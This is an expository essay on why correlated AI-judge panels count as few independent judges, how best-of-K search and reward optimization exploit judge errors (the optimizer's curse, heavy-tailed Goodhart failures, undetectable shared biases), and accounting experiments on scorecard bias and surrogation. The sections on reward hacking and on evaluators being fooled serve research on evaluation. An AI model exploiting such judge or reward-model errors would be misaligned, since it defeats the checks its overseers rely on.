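A panel's effective size is the number of judges with independent errors whose average would have the same error variance as the panel's. If the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, is 0.5, five judges count as 1.67 independent judges and ten count as 1.82. However many judges are added, the panel never counts as more than 1/ρ, or two, independent judges. Even with ρ = 0.1, a hundred judges count as only about nine.

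The idea is older than AI judges. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that the upper limits on what a group of dependent sources can contribute "tend to be remarkably low". *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the same formula to AI judges and finds that nine judges give two effective votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten judges count as about 3.5. The effective number of judges describes only the average error, and Hossain and colleagues point out that an average correlation doesn't show which judges fail together.

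In 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors to the Dutch chain Holland Casino competed for €100,000 by guessing how many small objects were in a transparent container, and many guessed more than once. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) divides the error in each guess into three parts: a bias shared by the whole crowd, a bias particular to the person, and noise that changes from guess to guess. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise. The variance of the personal biases was about twice that of the noise, so, setting aside the shared bias, one person's guesses had a correlation of about 2/3. By the formula, averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person should then be as accurate as averaging one guess each from about 1.5 people. The paper's estimates of that number ranged from 1.46 to 1.57 after the effect of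 learning between guesses was excluded.

Averaging across different people also removes personal biases, but not biases the whole crowd shares. More than 150,000 people played each year, yet their average guess was 19 per cent too low in 2013, 32 per cent too low in 2014 and 86 per cent too high in 2015. (These are geometric means, which a few enormous guesses distort less.) Anyone who used the averages to pick the fullest container would have chosen the one from 2015, although the one from 2014 held about 1,200 more objects. The ranking was wrong because the crowd's bias differed between containers. If the crowd had guessed 30 per cent too low every year, the ranking would have been right.

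### Choosing the best of many responses

A developer who keeps the best of K responses by the judges' average score is also ranking them. If the judges score every response 2 points too high, the same response still wins. Errors matter only when they vary between responses, because the highest score then tends to go to a response that the judges overrate. This is known as the optimizer's curse, which *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) traces to work published in 1984 and 2006.

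Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, combine the optimizer's curse with the variance formula. Leaving aside constant offsets, they prove that the winner's average score overstates its quality, on average, by at most

√(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. For errors that follow a bell curve, v is the variance of the mean error. For other errors, it is the variance of a bell curve that falls off slowly enough to cover them.

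The proof uses the fact that the winner's error can't be larger than the largest error among the K responses. For any positive number λ, exp(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λ × error) over all K responses, and each term in that sum averages at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. Setting λ = √(2 log K / v) minimizes this bound and gives the formula.

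If σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the limit with one judge and 1,000 responses is 3.72. Five judges lower v to 0.6 and the limit to 2.88. Even unlimited judges lower v only to 0.5 and the limit to 2.63. If the developer then searches 1,000,000 responses instead of 1,000, the limit returns to 3.72, which cancels the entire reduction from adding judges.

A panel that counts as n judges has the same limit with Kⁿ responses as a single judge has with K. The five judges in the example count as 1.67, so with 100,000 responses their limit is 3.72, the same as a single judge's with 1,000. Five judges with independent errors would reach that limit with 1,000⁵ responses, or a million billion. Reducing the correlation between judges therefore protects far more than adding similar judges.

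These figures are upper limits, and typical values are lower. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve with variance 1 averages 3.24, while the formula gives 3.72. The gap is wider in small searches. For four draws, Hu and Tang give a true average of 1.03, while the formula gives 1.67. The winning response also usually doesn't have the largest error, because its quality helped it win. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, which searched up to 32 responses, the winner's overstatement never averaged more than 56 per cent of the limit.

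If quality also follows a bell curve with variance 1 and is unrelated to the errors, the winner's score beats the average response's by √(1 + v) times the average largest draw from a standard bell curve. That largest draw averages 3.24 for 1,000 responses and 4.86 for 1,000,000. On average, v/(1 + v) of the winner's lead is error, and the rest is real quality.

| Judges | Responses | v | Limit on overstatement | Typical overstatement | Typical quality of winner |
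|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.72 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 2.56 |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.63 | 1.32 | 2.65 |
| Unlimited | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 3.72 | 1.99 | 3.97 |

With one judge, half of the winner's lead is error. Averaging the scores of unlimited judges reduces that share to a third, no matter how many responses are searched. Searching 1,000,000 responses instead of 1,000 makes the winning score less believable, but it also finds a much better response.

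Afrin and Shihab also give a limit for how much quality the developer loses by missing the best of the K responses. It is 2√(2v log K), twice the limit on overstatement, because the judges may both overrate the winner and underrate the best response. This limit is very loose in the example. With one judge and 1,000 responses it is 7.43, but the typical loss is 3.24 − 2.29 = 0.95.

### When more search makes responses worse

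In the table, more search keeps improving quality because very large errors are so rare under a bell curve. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers other kinds of error, assuming that quality has an upper limit and that errors don't depend on quality. The effect of more search then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Under a bell curve with variance 1, an error of 6 is about 245 times less likely than an error of 5. A very high score therefore probably belongs to a good response with a large error, since a bad response would have needed an even larger one. As K grows, the winner's quality approaches the maximum. Under a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, each extra unit of error reduces the likelihood by the same factor, however large the error already is. The winner's quality levels off between the average and the maximum. With even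 heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, an error of 101 is almost as likely as an error of 100. An extreme score is hardly any evidence of quality, and with enough search the winner is no better than a response picked at random.

Choosing the highest-scoring responses can be worse than choosing at random, even when the errors follow a bell curve. If the errors vary most on bad responses, the highest scores go mostly to bad responses. This might happen with judges who score sound answers consistently but impressive-looking nonsense erratically. Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the problem. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, a score could have a ranking accuracy of 83 per cent and still fail in this way.

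Averaging does little to protect against heavy-tailed errors. If one of five judges overrates a response by 100 points, the average is still 20 points too high. The median would remove that error, but no way of combining the scores helps if all five judges overrate the response by 100.

Afrin and Shihab derive their limit by assuming that there are no heavy tails and that the errors in the search resemble those in the sample the developer used to estimate v. The second assumption is hard to check, because a long search depends on the very highest scores. With 64 responses, the winner comes from the top 1 per cent of scores about half the time. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top 0.1 per cent has little effect until K approaches 1,000, so a developer who tests 100 responses may not detect it.

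When a search adapts to the judges' scores, the limit still holds if the errors average zero and have the same light tails at every step, whatever the earlier scores were. Training can easily break this condition. If the judges overrate a confident tone and training makes a language model write confidently all the time, the judges will overrate its typical response as well as its best one.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a similar limit on how much training can raise the reward. The limit grows with the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The same reasoning applies to the error in the reward, so the further a model moves, the more its score may overstate its quality.

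This result also requires light-tailed errors. Many developers penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite this penalty and be no better than it was at the start. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails.

### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

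When five judges give nearly the same score, it is natural to trust them more. Disagreement has an obvious measure, the average squared gap between each judge's score and the panel's mean. The shared error c is in every score and in the mean, so it drops out of the gaps. If the judges have no constant offsets of their own,

average disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

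A panel whose judges agree more can be less accurate. Suppose five judges share an error with variance 1, and each judge's own error has variance 0.1. Their disagreement is only 0.08, but the error in their mean score has variance 1.02. In a second panel of five, the judges share no error, and each judge's own error has variance 2. Their disagreement is 1.6, twenty times as high, but the error in their mean score has a variance of only 0.4.

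Better statistics can't solve this without extra assumptions. Afrin and Shihab's proof takes any feature h that averages zero across responses, such as how much longer a response is than usual. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

score = q + eⱼ = (q + h) + (eⱼ − h)

When judges give longer responses higher scores, the longer responses may really be better, or the judges may share a bias towards length. The scores would be identical either way, so no calculation on them can show which explanation is right, however many judges there are.

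The method in *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates quality from the judges' shared errors without using known correct answers. It assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If a shared preference for length has a stronger influence, the method could identify length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings where the assumption is in doubt.

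Medical researchers have the same problem when they have several imperfect tests for a disease and no definitive one. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) covers tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. The researchers report that with ten tests or fewer, it is usually very hard to tell which of two models of the tests' shared errors is right, even though the models give substantially different estimates of the tests' accuracy. They think some patients need to be given a definitive test where the disease is uncommon.

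### Checking against an outside measure

An outside check is separate evidence about quality, such as an expert's rating or a set of automatic tests for a piece of code. The developer can subtract it from the judges' scores and treat what is left as their error. But most checks are noisy too. If the check gives q + η, where η is its own error, then judge j appears to have made an error of

(q + eⱼ) − (q + η) = eⱼ − η

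The term −η is the same for every judge, so it looks like a shared error. If η has variance τ² and is unrelated to the judges' errors, it adds τ² to the estimated variance of the mean error and leaves disagreement between judges unchanged. A developer with good judges and a noisy check could easily conclude that the judges share a serious bias.

Afrin and Shihab correct for this with a second check, whose errors must be unrelated to those of the first check and of the judges. For each response, the developer calculates the panel's apparent error twice, once against each check, and multiplies the results. Over many responses, the terms containing a check's noise average to zero, leaving the panel's average squared error, which is the variance the developer wants.

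In a simulation of four judges with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the true variance was 0.625. With a single check, the estimate was 0.871 when the check's noise variance was 0.25, and 1.626 when it was 1. With two checks, the estimate stayed at about 0.62 throughout.

The correction fails if a check shares the judges' mistakes. Suppose one of the two checks makes the same error c that the four judges share. Subtracting that check removes c along with the quality, so the estimate falls to 0.125 even if the other check is sound, and the panel looks five times better than it is. If the checks share an error with each other but not with the judges, the panel looks worse than it is.

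Two language models from different companies are therefore not automatically independent checks. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the checks work in different ways, such as an exact test of a mathematical answer and a separate judge. Even a perfect check may not show why errors coincide, because some items are hard for everyone, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out.

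A firm guarantee also requires checking many pairs of responses. For scores between 0 and 1, Afrin and Shihab's method adds a safety margin to the estimated variance. With 80 checked pairs, the margin is 0.61, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing it to about 0.02 takes around 100,000 pairs. A much smaller sample may be enough to notice a large shared error, but not to rule one out.

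## Experiments on people who judge others with a scorecard

The calculations so far assume that somebody applies the chosen weights exactly. But in many companies, a supervisor reads the scorecard and chooses a rating, and nobody can tell how much each measure counted. If supervisors ignore half of the measures, a firm gains little by adding those. Since 2000, accounting researchers have tested how people read scorecards, mostly by asking business students to rate fictional managers.

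### Two divisions of a clothing company

Divisions with different strategies need different measures, so a supervisor of several divisions usually sees two kinds. Common measures appear on every division's scorecard, while each unique measure appears on only one. Lipe and Salterio (2000), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, tested whether evaluators use both.

They asked 58 MBA students to rate the managers of two divisions of a clothing company on a 100-point scale. One division, RadWear, sold clothes to urban teenagers. The other, WorkWear, sold uniforms to businesses. The students read about each division's strategy and saw its scorecard, which gave a target and a result for 16 measures. Each of the four groups on a scorecard contained two common measures and two unique ones. Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, reused the materials and list all the measures:

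| Group | Both divisions | RadWear only | WorkWear only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Return on sales; sales growth | Sales from new stores; sales per square foot | Sales per visit; catalogue sales |
| Customer | Satisfaction rating; repeat sales | Mystery shopper rating; returns by customers | Customers who buy from no other supplier; referrals |
| Internal process | Returns to suppliers; markdowns | Major brands per store; sales from new lines | Orders filled within a week; errors in catalogue orders |
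| Learning and growth | Staff suggestions; training hours | Length of service of sales staff; stores with computers | Sales managers with MBAs; staff with database certificates |

Both divisions beat their target on every measure, but by different margins. Some students saw common measures that favoured RadWear, and others saw common measures that favoured WorkWear. Lipe and Salterio varied the unique measures in the same way, which made four combinations. Gagne and colleagues put the stronger results at an average of about 10.6 per cent above target and the weaker ones at about 6.5 per cent.

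Students rated a manager higher when the common measures were better, but the unique measures, which made up half of each scorecard, had no detectable effect. Lipe and Salterio concluded that only the common measures affected the evaluations. With 58 students, the experiment can't rule out that the unique measures had a small effect.

The neglected half of the measures also tracked most of what the divisions were trying to do. RadWear planned to grow by opening new stores and stocking more brands. The only measures that tracked either plan directly were sales from new stores and the number of major brands per store, and both were unique to RadWear. WorkWear had started a catalogue, and none of the common measures showed how it was doing.

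### Common measures and financial measures

Only two of the eight common measures in this experiment were financial, and so were two of each division's eight unique ones. Students who cared only about money would have noticed that new stores were selling well or that the catalogue was doing badly. The layout of the scorecards therefore doesn't support the conclusion, which readers sometimes draw, that people look only at financial results. Taylor (2004), for example, summarised the experiment for an accounting website and concluded that evaluators still rely on "common, financial measures".

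Common measures and financial measures overlap more in real companies than in the experiments. *Mitigating Common Measures Bias* (Weiler, 2020), a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, explains that financial measures are nearly always numbers that divisions calculate in the same way, and that companies have to add them up for the published accounts. Measures of service or skills often stay within the division that devised them. A supervisor who favours common measures may therefore favour financial ones without meaning to, and a firm that adds non-financial measures to curb a fixation on profit could find that supervisors give them little weight.

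### Comparing like with like

The usual explanation for the bias comes from an older series of experiments. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, showed people pairs of students and asked them to compare the two students' likely college grades. Each student had two scores. One was for something both students had a score for, such as English skills, and the other was for something different for each student, such as quantitative aptitude for one and the need to achieve success for the other. People gave more weight to a score when both students had it.

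Slovic and MacPhillamy's explanation is that comparing two things on the same scale takes less mental effort than comparing them on different scales. At the clothing company, if RadWear's return on sales is 27 per cent and WorkWear's is 25, RadWear is ahead. But suppose RadWear gets 36 per cent of its sales from new stores, against a target of 30, and WorkWear gets 24 per cent from its catalogue, against a target of 20. Each has beaten its target by a fifth. To say which manager did better, the evaluator would have to judge which target was harder to reach and which achievement matters more to the company.

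People seem to keep this bias even when they know about it. Over five experiments, Slovic and MacPhillamy found that warning people not to give the shared score extra weight didn't remove the effect, and neither did telling them the correct answers and rewarding accuracy. The bias also persisted when all the scores had the same average and spread, so people weren't just avoiding unfamiliar scales.

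More recent work supports the general idea that ease of comparison directs attention. In *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024) ran two online experiments in which 954 adults chose between options with several attributes. They argue that some well-known effects of context on choice are hard to reproduce partly because researchers present the attributes in different formats, which changes what people attend to.

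Some preference for common measures is reasonable. If a recession hurts sales growth in both divisions, comparing their sales growth removes most of the bad luck. Suppose each division's figure contains an error with variance σ², and the two errors have correlation ρ. The error in the gap between the divisions then has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)

For two unique measures with unrelated errors, ρ is zero and the variance is 2σ². With ρ = 0.5, a comparison on a common measure has half that error variance. If all the measures are equally relevant to the manager's performance, the common one should get twice the weight of the unique pair. This could justify giving moderately more weight to common measures, but not ignoring unique ones.

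### Getting evaluators to use the whole scorecard

Most of the later experiments test possible remedies. Four teams published theirs in articles that also have the main title *The Balanced Scorecard*: Banker, Chang and Pizzini (2004), Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004), Humphreys and Trotman (2011), and Kang and Fredin (2012).

One remedy is to tell evaluators what the measures are for. Banker and colleagues gave only some evaluators detailed information about each business unit's strategy and how the measures related to it. These evaluators gave more weight to measures linked to the strategy than to common measures, while the others did the reverse. Even so, Banker and colleagues confirmed that evaluators relied more on common measures than on unique ones.

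In two experiments, Humphreys and Trotman varied whether evaluators knew the strategy and whether all or only some of the measures were linked to it. According to Weiler, the bias disappeared only when evaluators knew the strategy and every measure on the scorecard was linked to it. Few companies may meet both conditions, since many of the firms in Marr's survey didn't draw diagrams of how their measures were connected.

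Libby and colleagues considered whether evaluators might also pass over unique measures because they aren't trying hard enough or don't trust the figures. To encourage effort, the researchers told some evaluators that they would have to justify their ratings to a superior. To encourage trust, they gave some evaluators a report in which an outside party vouched for the scorecard's measures. Either step led evaluators to use the unique measures more. The outside report is also relevant to gaming, because a real check of this kind might make the figures harder to falsify.

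Roberts, Albright and Hibbets (2004) changed the procedure instead. As Weiler describes it, their evaluators first scored each of the 16 measures separately. A fixed rule then combined these into a composite score, which the evaluators could adjust before giving a final rating. The procedure reduced the bias, since evaluators could not skip the unique measures. The bias could still return when they adjusted the composite score, but they would have to disregard a measure deliberately.

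Training has a more mixed record. Dilla and Steinbart (2005) taught a class about scorecards over two sessions, in which students read about the method and designed scorecards for two businesses. The students then used both common and unique measures in their evaluations. But the whole class took the training, and Weiler points out that other explanations are hard to exclude without an untrained group for comparison. The gap between sessions may also have helped by giving students time to think about what they had learned.

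Feedback can work if it tells evaluators something about the task. In Kang and Fredin's experiment, evaluators whose supervisor suggested how to use a scorecard used more of the unique measures than the others did. It is hard to tell how far they had changed their minds and how far they were doing what the boss wanted. Kang and Fredin note that lower-level managers may experience clear guidance from the top as pressure. The reason for the change may not matter to a company as long as the guidance continues.

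Krumwiede and colleagues (2013) instead told evaluators after each round which measures had predicted later performance. This too reduced the bias, and people with long experience of evaluating staff were less prone to it to begin with. Slovic and MacPhillamy's subjects had received only the correct answers, so they could see that they were wrong but not which scores they had misjudged. That may be why their feedback failed, though the experiments differ in many other ways.

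The layout of a scorecard can affect ratings even when the numbers stay the same. In a second study, published in 2002, Lipe and Salterio compared plain lists of measures with scorecards that sorted them into the usual four groups. They also varied whether the good results were all in one group or spread across all four. Weiler reports that both the sorting and the placement affected evaluations, apparently because people handle a long scorecard one group at a time. Two managers with equally good results could therefore receive different ratings because those results appear in different parts of the page.

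Salterio, in *Balancing the scorecard through academic accounting research*, later criticised this line of work, including his own. He argued that researchers had borrowed a kind of psychology that dwells on human limitations, and so missed the chance to design information that suits people's strengths. Having people score each measure first is closer to what he had in mind than demonstrating the bias again.

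### Experiments in which unique measures counted

Gagne and colleagues obtained the opposite result from the original one. They thought that Lipe and Salterio's students might have ignored the unique measures because the differences were so small, about 4 percentage points, and because every result was above target. In their own version, a result was either 20 per cent above target or 20 per cent below it. Their subjects were 24 MBA students and 16 final-year accounting students, two of whom gave unusable answers. The average ratings were:

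| | Unique measures above target | Unique measures below target |
|---|---|---|
| Common measures above target | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| Common measures below target | 75.0 | 68.8 |

Good unique results raised the rating by 13.5 points, averaged over the common measures. If the unique measures had no effect, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 0.004 (the p-value). Good common results raised the rating by 8.7 points, with a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Gagne and colleagues concluded that people do use unique measures and that their study refutes the earlier claim.

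The experiment refutes the idea that evaluators ignore unique measures, but it provides much weaker evidence about whether they favour common ones. The two effects differ by 4.8 points, and each has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A more serious difficulty is that both divisions always had the same pattern of results. If RadWear was 20 per cent below target on its unique measures, so was WorkWear. Lipe and Salterio had tested whether a manager gets credit for doing better than another manager on unique measures, but in the new version neither manager ever did better. If people favour common measures because they make comparison easy, the bias had little chance to appear, since the common measures showed no gap between the divisions. Gagne and colleagues attribute the contrary result to the larger differences and the missed targets, but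 the divisions' matching results could also explain it.

The ratings also suggest that evaluators check whether a manager has met the targets. Missing the targets on the unique measures alone lowered a manager's rating by 20.8 points, and missing those on the common measures alone lowered it by 16, but missing both lowered it by only 22.2. Evaluators seem to have treated missing one set of targets as almost as bad as missing both, as if they were applying minimum levels. With only 38 people, though, this pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.103).

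Weiler brought back the comparison between the two divisions and made the performance gap somewhat larger than Lipe and Salterio's. The 108 participants in his first experiment were undergraduates with little work experience. WorkWear always did better than RadWear, either on the common measures or on the unique ones. It was 8 per cent above target on the measures where it led, and all the other results for both divisions were 2 per cent above target.

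When WorkWear led on common measures, students rated its manager about 5 points higher than RadWear's. When it led by the same margin on unique measures, they rated its manager about 0.2 points lower in one version of the story and 1 point higher in the other. The company encouraged its divisions to compete in one version and to cooperate in the other, which made little difference. The bias therefore reappeared when the divisions' performance differed by 6 percentage points, as long as both met their targets.

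Half of the students then watched a three-minute video about the balanced scorecard, while the other half watched one about how to use a semicolon. Afterwards, they all rated the same managers again from the same figures. The scorecard video led students to say they gave more importance to many of the non-financial measures, but across all the students it had no significant effect on the ratings. Asking supervisors which measures they take into account may therefore be a poor way to find out.

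For the second experiment, Weiler recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 73 of them had studied something other than business. Surprisingly, they showed no bias toward common measures. They rated WorkWear's manager 5 to 6 points higher whether the division led on common or on unique measures. A longer training exercise, with slides, a task and a quiz, again changed the importance that participants said they gave to some measures, but there was no bias for it to reduce.

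Weiler suggests that business students may be drawn to measures they know from their courses. In the first experiment, students called common measures more important than unique ones in the financial and customer groups of measures, but less important in the other two groups. If familiarity is the cause, the apparent bias towards common measures is partly a bias towards well-known ones, such as return on sales and customer satisfaction.

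The second experiment is weak support for this idea. People on Mechanical Turk differ from undergraduates in age, experience and many other ways, not only in their degree. Also, WorkWear did better in every version, so people who liked WorkWear's business would have rated its manager higher in both conditions. Weiler's questionnaires showed no sign of such a preference, but a version in which RadWear did better would have been a stronger test.

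The experiments support a narrower claim than the original one. Evaluators often overlook moderate differences on unique measures when every unit has met its targets, but they notice large failures. It is uncertain how strong the bias is among experienced supervisors, because most of the evidence comes from students and Krumwiede and colleagues found less bias in people who had evaluated staff for years.

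### From biased ratings to gaming

These experiments couldn't show whether managers game measures, because the managers were fictional and couldn't change their behaviour in response to a rating. It is natural to infer that real managers would drop whatever their supervisor overlooks. Lipe and Salterio drew a similar inference, that if evaluators ignore a measure when they judge performance afterwards, people are likely to ignore it when they make decisions. But Weiler lists the effect on managers' later effort as something researchers still need to test.

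The inference depends on managers working out what their supervisor overlooks. A manager who gets one unexplained rating a year would need several years, or word from colleagues, to learn that the catalogue figures don't count. Managers must also care more about the rating than about the neglected work. Some will keep building the catalogue because they expect it to succeed or are proud of it. Others may treat the measure as the goal it stands for, which accounting researchers call surrogation, and try to raise their score whether or not they are rewarded for it.

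If managers do learn which measures count, the harm may be large. The branch manager who could falsify records stopped only when the firm gave an audit a negative weight. Suppose the firm audits only this branch, so that the audit is a unique measure, and the supervisor overlooks it but uses the sales score and the service log as intended. Falsifying then pays so well that the firm makes a loss. The firm would do better to pay a flat wage, even though its scorecard looks perfect on paper.

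That is an extreme case, since an audit that found widespread falsification would probably get a supervisor's attention. Gagne and colleagues' evaluators reacted strongly to missed targets on unique measures, so a shrewd manager might keep every unique measure just above its target and put all remaining effort into the common ones. Satisfactory results across the scorecard could hide this effort distortion, and no experiment has yet tested for it.

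Managers gain nothing from inflating a score that their supervisor overlooks, so the measures neglected because of this bias may well be the least manipulated ones on the scorecard. An auditor could use them to check the others. If RadWear reported record customer satisfaction while its mystery shoppers gave it low ratings, the shoppers' ratings, a unique measure, would be a reason to look into the satisfaction score, a common one. But the experiments give little reason to expect that a supervisor comparing two divisions would notice the discrepancy. They also don't test this directly, because they presented the scores as true and never asked evaluators to find a false one.

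The remedies could also affect gaming differently. Scoring each measure and combining the scores by a fixed rule stops evaluators from overlooking unique measures, so managers have more reason to do the work those measures reflect. It also makes the reward for each score predictable, which helps a manager who wants to find the easiest one to inflate. An outside check on the figures makes inflation harder and, in Libby and colleagues' experiment, led evaluators to use the unique measures more. Of these remedies, only the outside check plausibly reduces both effort distortion and manipulation.

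Supervisors outside the laboratory have behaved similarly. At one bank, those who awarded bonuses ignored many of the measures on the scorecard. Companies therefore have reason to compare past ratings with past scores to see which measures the ratings actually follow. If deleting half of the measures would have left two managers' ratings unchanged, those measures give nobody a reason to improve on them, even if the company's guidelines assign them half of the weight.

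## Experiments on people paid by one measure or several

Researchers have run fewer experiments on the people being rated. In these, participants manage or do the work themselves, and researchers vary how many measures determine their pay. These experiments provide more evidence about neglected work and muddled goals than about cheating, because researchers have rarely varied the number of scores when participants could falsify them.

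### Mistaking the score for the goal

A manager whose job is to satisfy customers may come to think of the survey score as customer satisfaction. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the term surrogation for this habit of treating a measure as the goal it stands for. Unlike a branch manager who knowingly falsifies records, someone who surrogates may sincerely believe that a higher score means happier customers, and can game the measure without intending to.

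It is hard to tell surrogation from ordinary self-interest. Suppose a shop manager can fund one of three projects, which would add the following points to customers' real satisfaction and to three measures of it:

| Project | Real satisfaction | Survey score | Repeat purchases | Complaints avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the staff | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Urge happy customers to fill in the survey | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
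| Give vouchers to customers who leave top marks and don't complain | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the manager's bonus depends only on the survey, the second project pays better than training, so choosing it doesn't show what the manager believes. To detect surrogation, researchers have to remove the incentive, or change it so that maximising the measure means giving up pay, and see whether the manager still picks the second project. Researchers have done both, and surrogation persisted each way.

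In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that people were most prone to surrogation, treating a measure as if it were the goal itself, when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal. They were less prone to it when their pay depended on several measures of that goal. The researchers explain that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager asked whether customers are satisfied might think only of this month's survey score. Having several measures presumably makes this substitution harder, since no single number is the obvious substitute. A manager who sees the survey score rise while repeat purchases stay flat also has a reason to wonder what the score means.

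Tying pay to metrics makes surrogation worse. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019) summarises advice from Harris and Tayler, who recommend using several metrics and loosening the link between metrics and pay. They also hold that a metric can cause some surrogation even when no pay depends on it. If so, each added measure is also one more thing to mistake for the goal. Managers might even treat a good scorecard as proof of a healthy business, which would have been a serious error at Analog Devices.

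Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, also found that pay matters. In this online experiment, 80 people recruited through Mechanical Turk read a short business case and made decisions as managers. Those on performance pay surrogated significantly more than those on fixed pay. The fictional company's culture, which stressed either control or flexibility, made no significant difference, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

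Akinyele expected the result for pay partly because people on performance pay have little reason to look beyond their targets. That is also true of people who understand exactly what the targets leave out, so some of what looks like surrogation here may be the multitask problem.

### Choosing a strategy and explaining decisions

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, tested two ways of involving managers in strategy. Managers who chose the strategy themselves surrogated less. The researchers were surprised to find no such benefit when managers deliberated about the strategy but did not choose it. This suggests that surrogation is not simply forgetfulness, since talking about the strategy should then have reduced it.

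They concluded that helping to choose the strategy appears to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" seems too strong, except as a comparison between the two kinds of involvement, because their own earlier experiments had reduced surrogation by basing pay on several measures. The result is still awkward for companies, because headquarters usually chooses the strategy and then explains it to everyone else in meetings.

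Letting people explain their decisions may also help. In Bentley (2019), *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, participants paid on an imperfect measure made less distorted decisions and surrogated less when they could explain their choices in writing, even though nobody could verify the explanations.

Bentley's explanation is that people first do what pays, and then come to believe that the measure reflects reality better than it does, perhaps because this makes their conduct easier to live with. The effect of written explanations was larger among people with a strong preference for consistency, which fits that account. If the account is right, adding a measure that rewards more of the real job might reduce surrogation indirectly, because people would distort their decisions less and have less to rationalise.

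Another possible remedy is to make the measurement system flexible rather than fixed. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) tested this with decisions about product innovation. Flexibility lowered surrogation significantly when the business environment was more dynamic and the investment decisions had opportunity costs. The benefit is therefore limited, but many companies work in such conditions.

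### One measure compared with three

*The Impact of the Number of Performance Measures and Incentive Framing* (van de Weghe and Bruggeman, 2006) is the most direct test of adding measures. Participants did a task with several dimensions under either one performance measure or three. The researchers also presented the incentive as either a bonus for doing well or a penalty for doing badly, which made four combinations.

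Participants with three measures put in more effort and divided it better among the parts of the task. Both results support using several measures, but they don't show that participants understood the goal any better. In the earlier branch example, adding an independent customer survey also led the manager to put in more effort and divide it better, without changing the manager's understanding of the goal.

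People also performed better under penalties than under bonuses. Van de Weghe and Bruggeman concluded that people's dislike of losing money mattered more than any feeling that penalties were unfair. The advantage of penalties was no larger with three measures than with one.

The penalty result may not be reliable. De Quidt, Fallucchi and colleagues (2016) compared bonus and penalty contracts and found no statistically detectable difference in effort, whether participants could tell during the task if they had met the standard or found out only at the end. A firm has better reasons to add a measure than to relabel its bonuses as penalties.

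Effort distortion also seems to occur outside the laboratory. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied Chinese factories where managers could see only how much each worker produced. The researchers hired inspectors to check quality in secret. When the factories introduced pay for quantity, workers produced more but quality fell, a trade-off that most earlier studies had not found so clearly. Because pay never depended on the inspections, the experiment shows the problem that adding a measure is meant to solve, but not how well adding one would work.

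### Reminding people of the goal or paying for more of it

An extra measure might improve behaviour by reminding people what they are trying to achieve, or by paying them for work that used to earn nothing. The difference matters for gaming, as the shop manager's three projects illustrate.

If the bonus depends on the sum of all three measures, training earns 11 points and urging customers to fill in the survey earns 5, so a manager who thinks only about money now prefers training to urging. But the vouchers earn 15 points without making anyone more satisfied, because all three measures share a blind spot. A manager who thinks only about money would therefore choose the vouchers. A manager whom the measures had reminded of the real goal might still choose training, but would have to give up 4 points of bonus.

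Van de Weghe and Bruggeman's comparison can't separate these effects, because their extra measures could both inform people and reward them. Choi and colleagues' first paper comes closer to separating them. Its measures all represented the same goal, and surrogation continued after the incentive ended, so money can't be the whole explanation. But several measures of one goal may still reward different parts of the job, as repeat purchases and complaints do in the shop.

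Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implied that incentive pay both attracts attention and induces effort. *Attention-Getting and/or Effort-Inducing?* tries to separate the two effects in a task with several dimensions. One way to separate them is to give people feedback on part of a task without paying them for it. In two experiments that varied pay and feedback separately, people paid for both parts of a task committed to both goals and divided their attention. Overall performance could be higher when people were paid for one part and only given feedback on the other.

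This is good evidence that a measure can be useful without affecting the bonus. A firm could tell its sales staff how customers rate them but base the bonus only on sales. The ratings might also stay more honest, since nobody would earn more by inflating them. But people may eventually ignore a number that never affects their pay.

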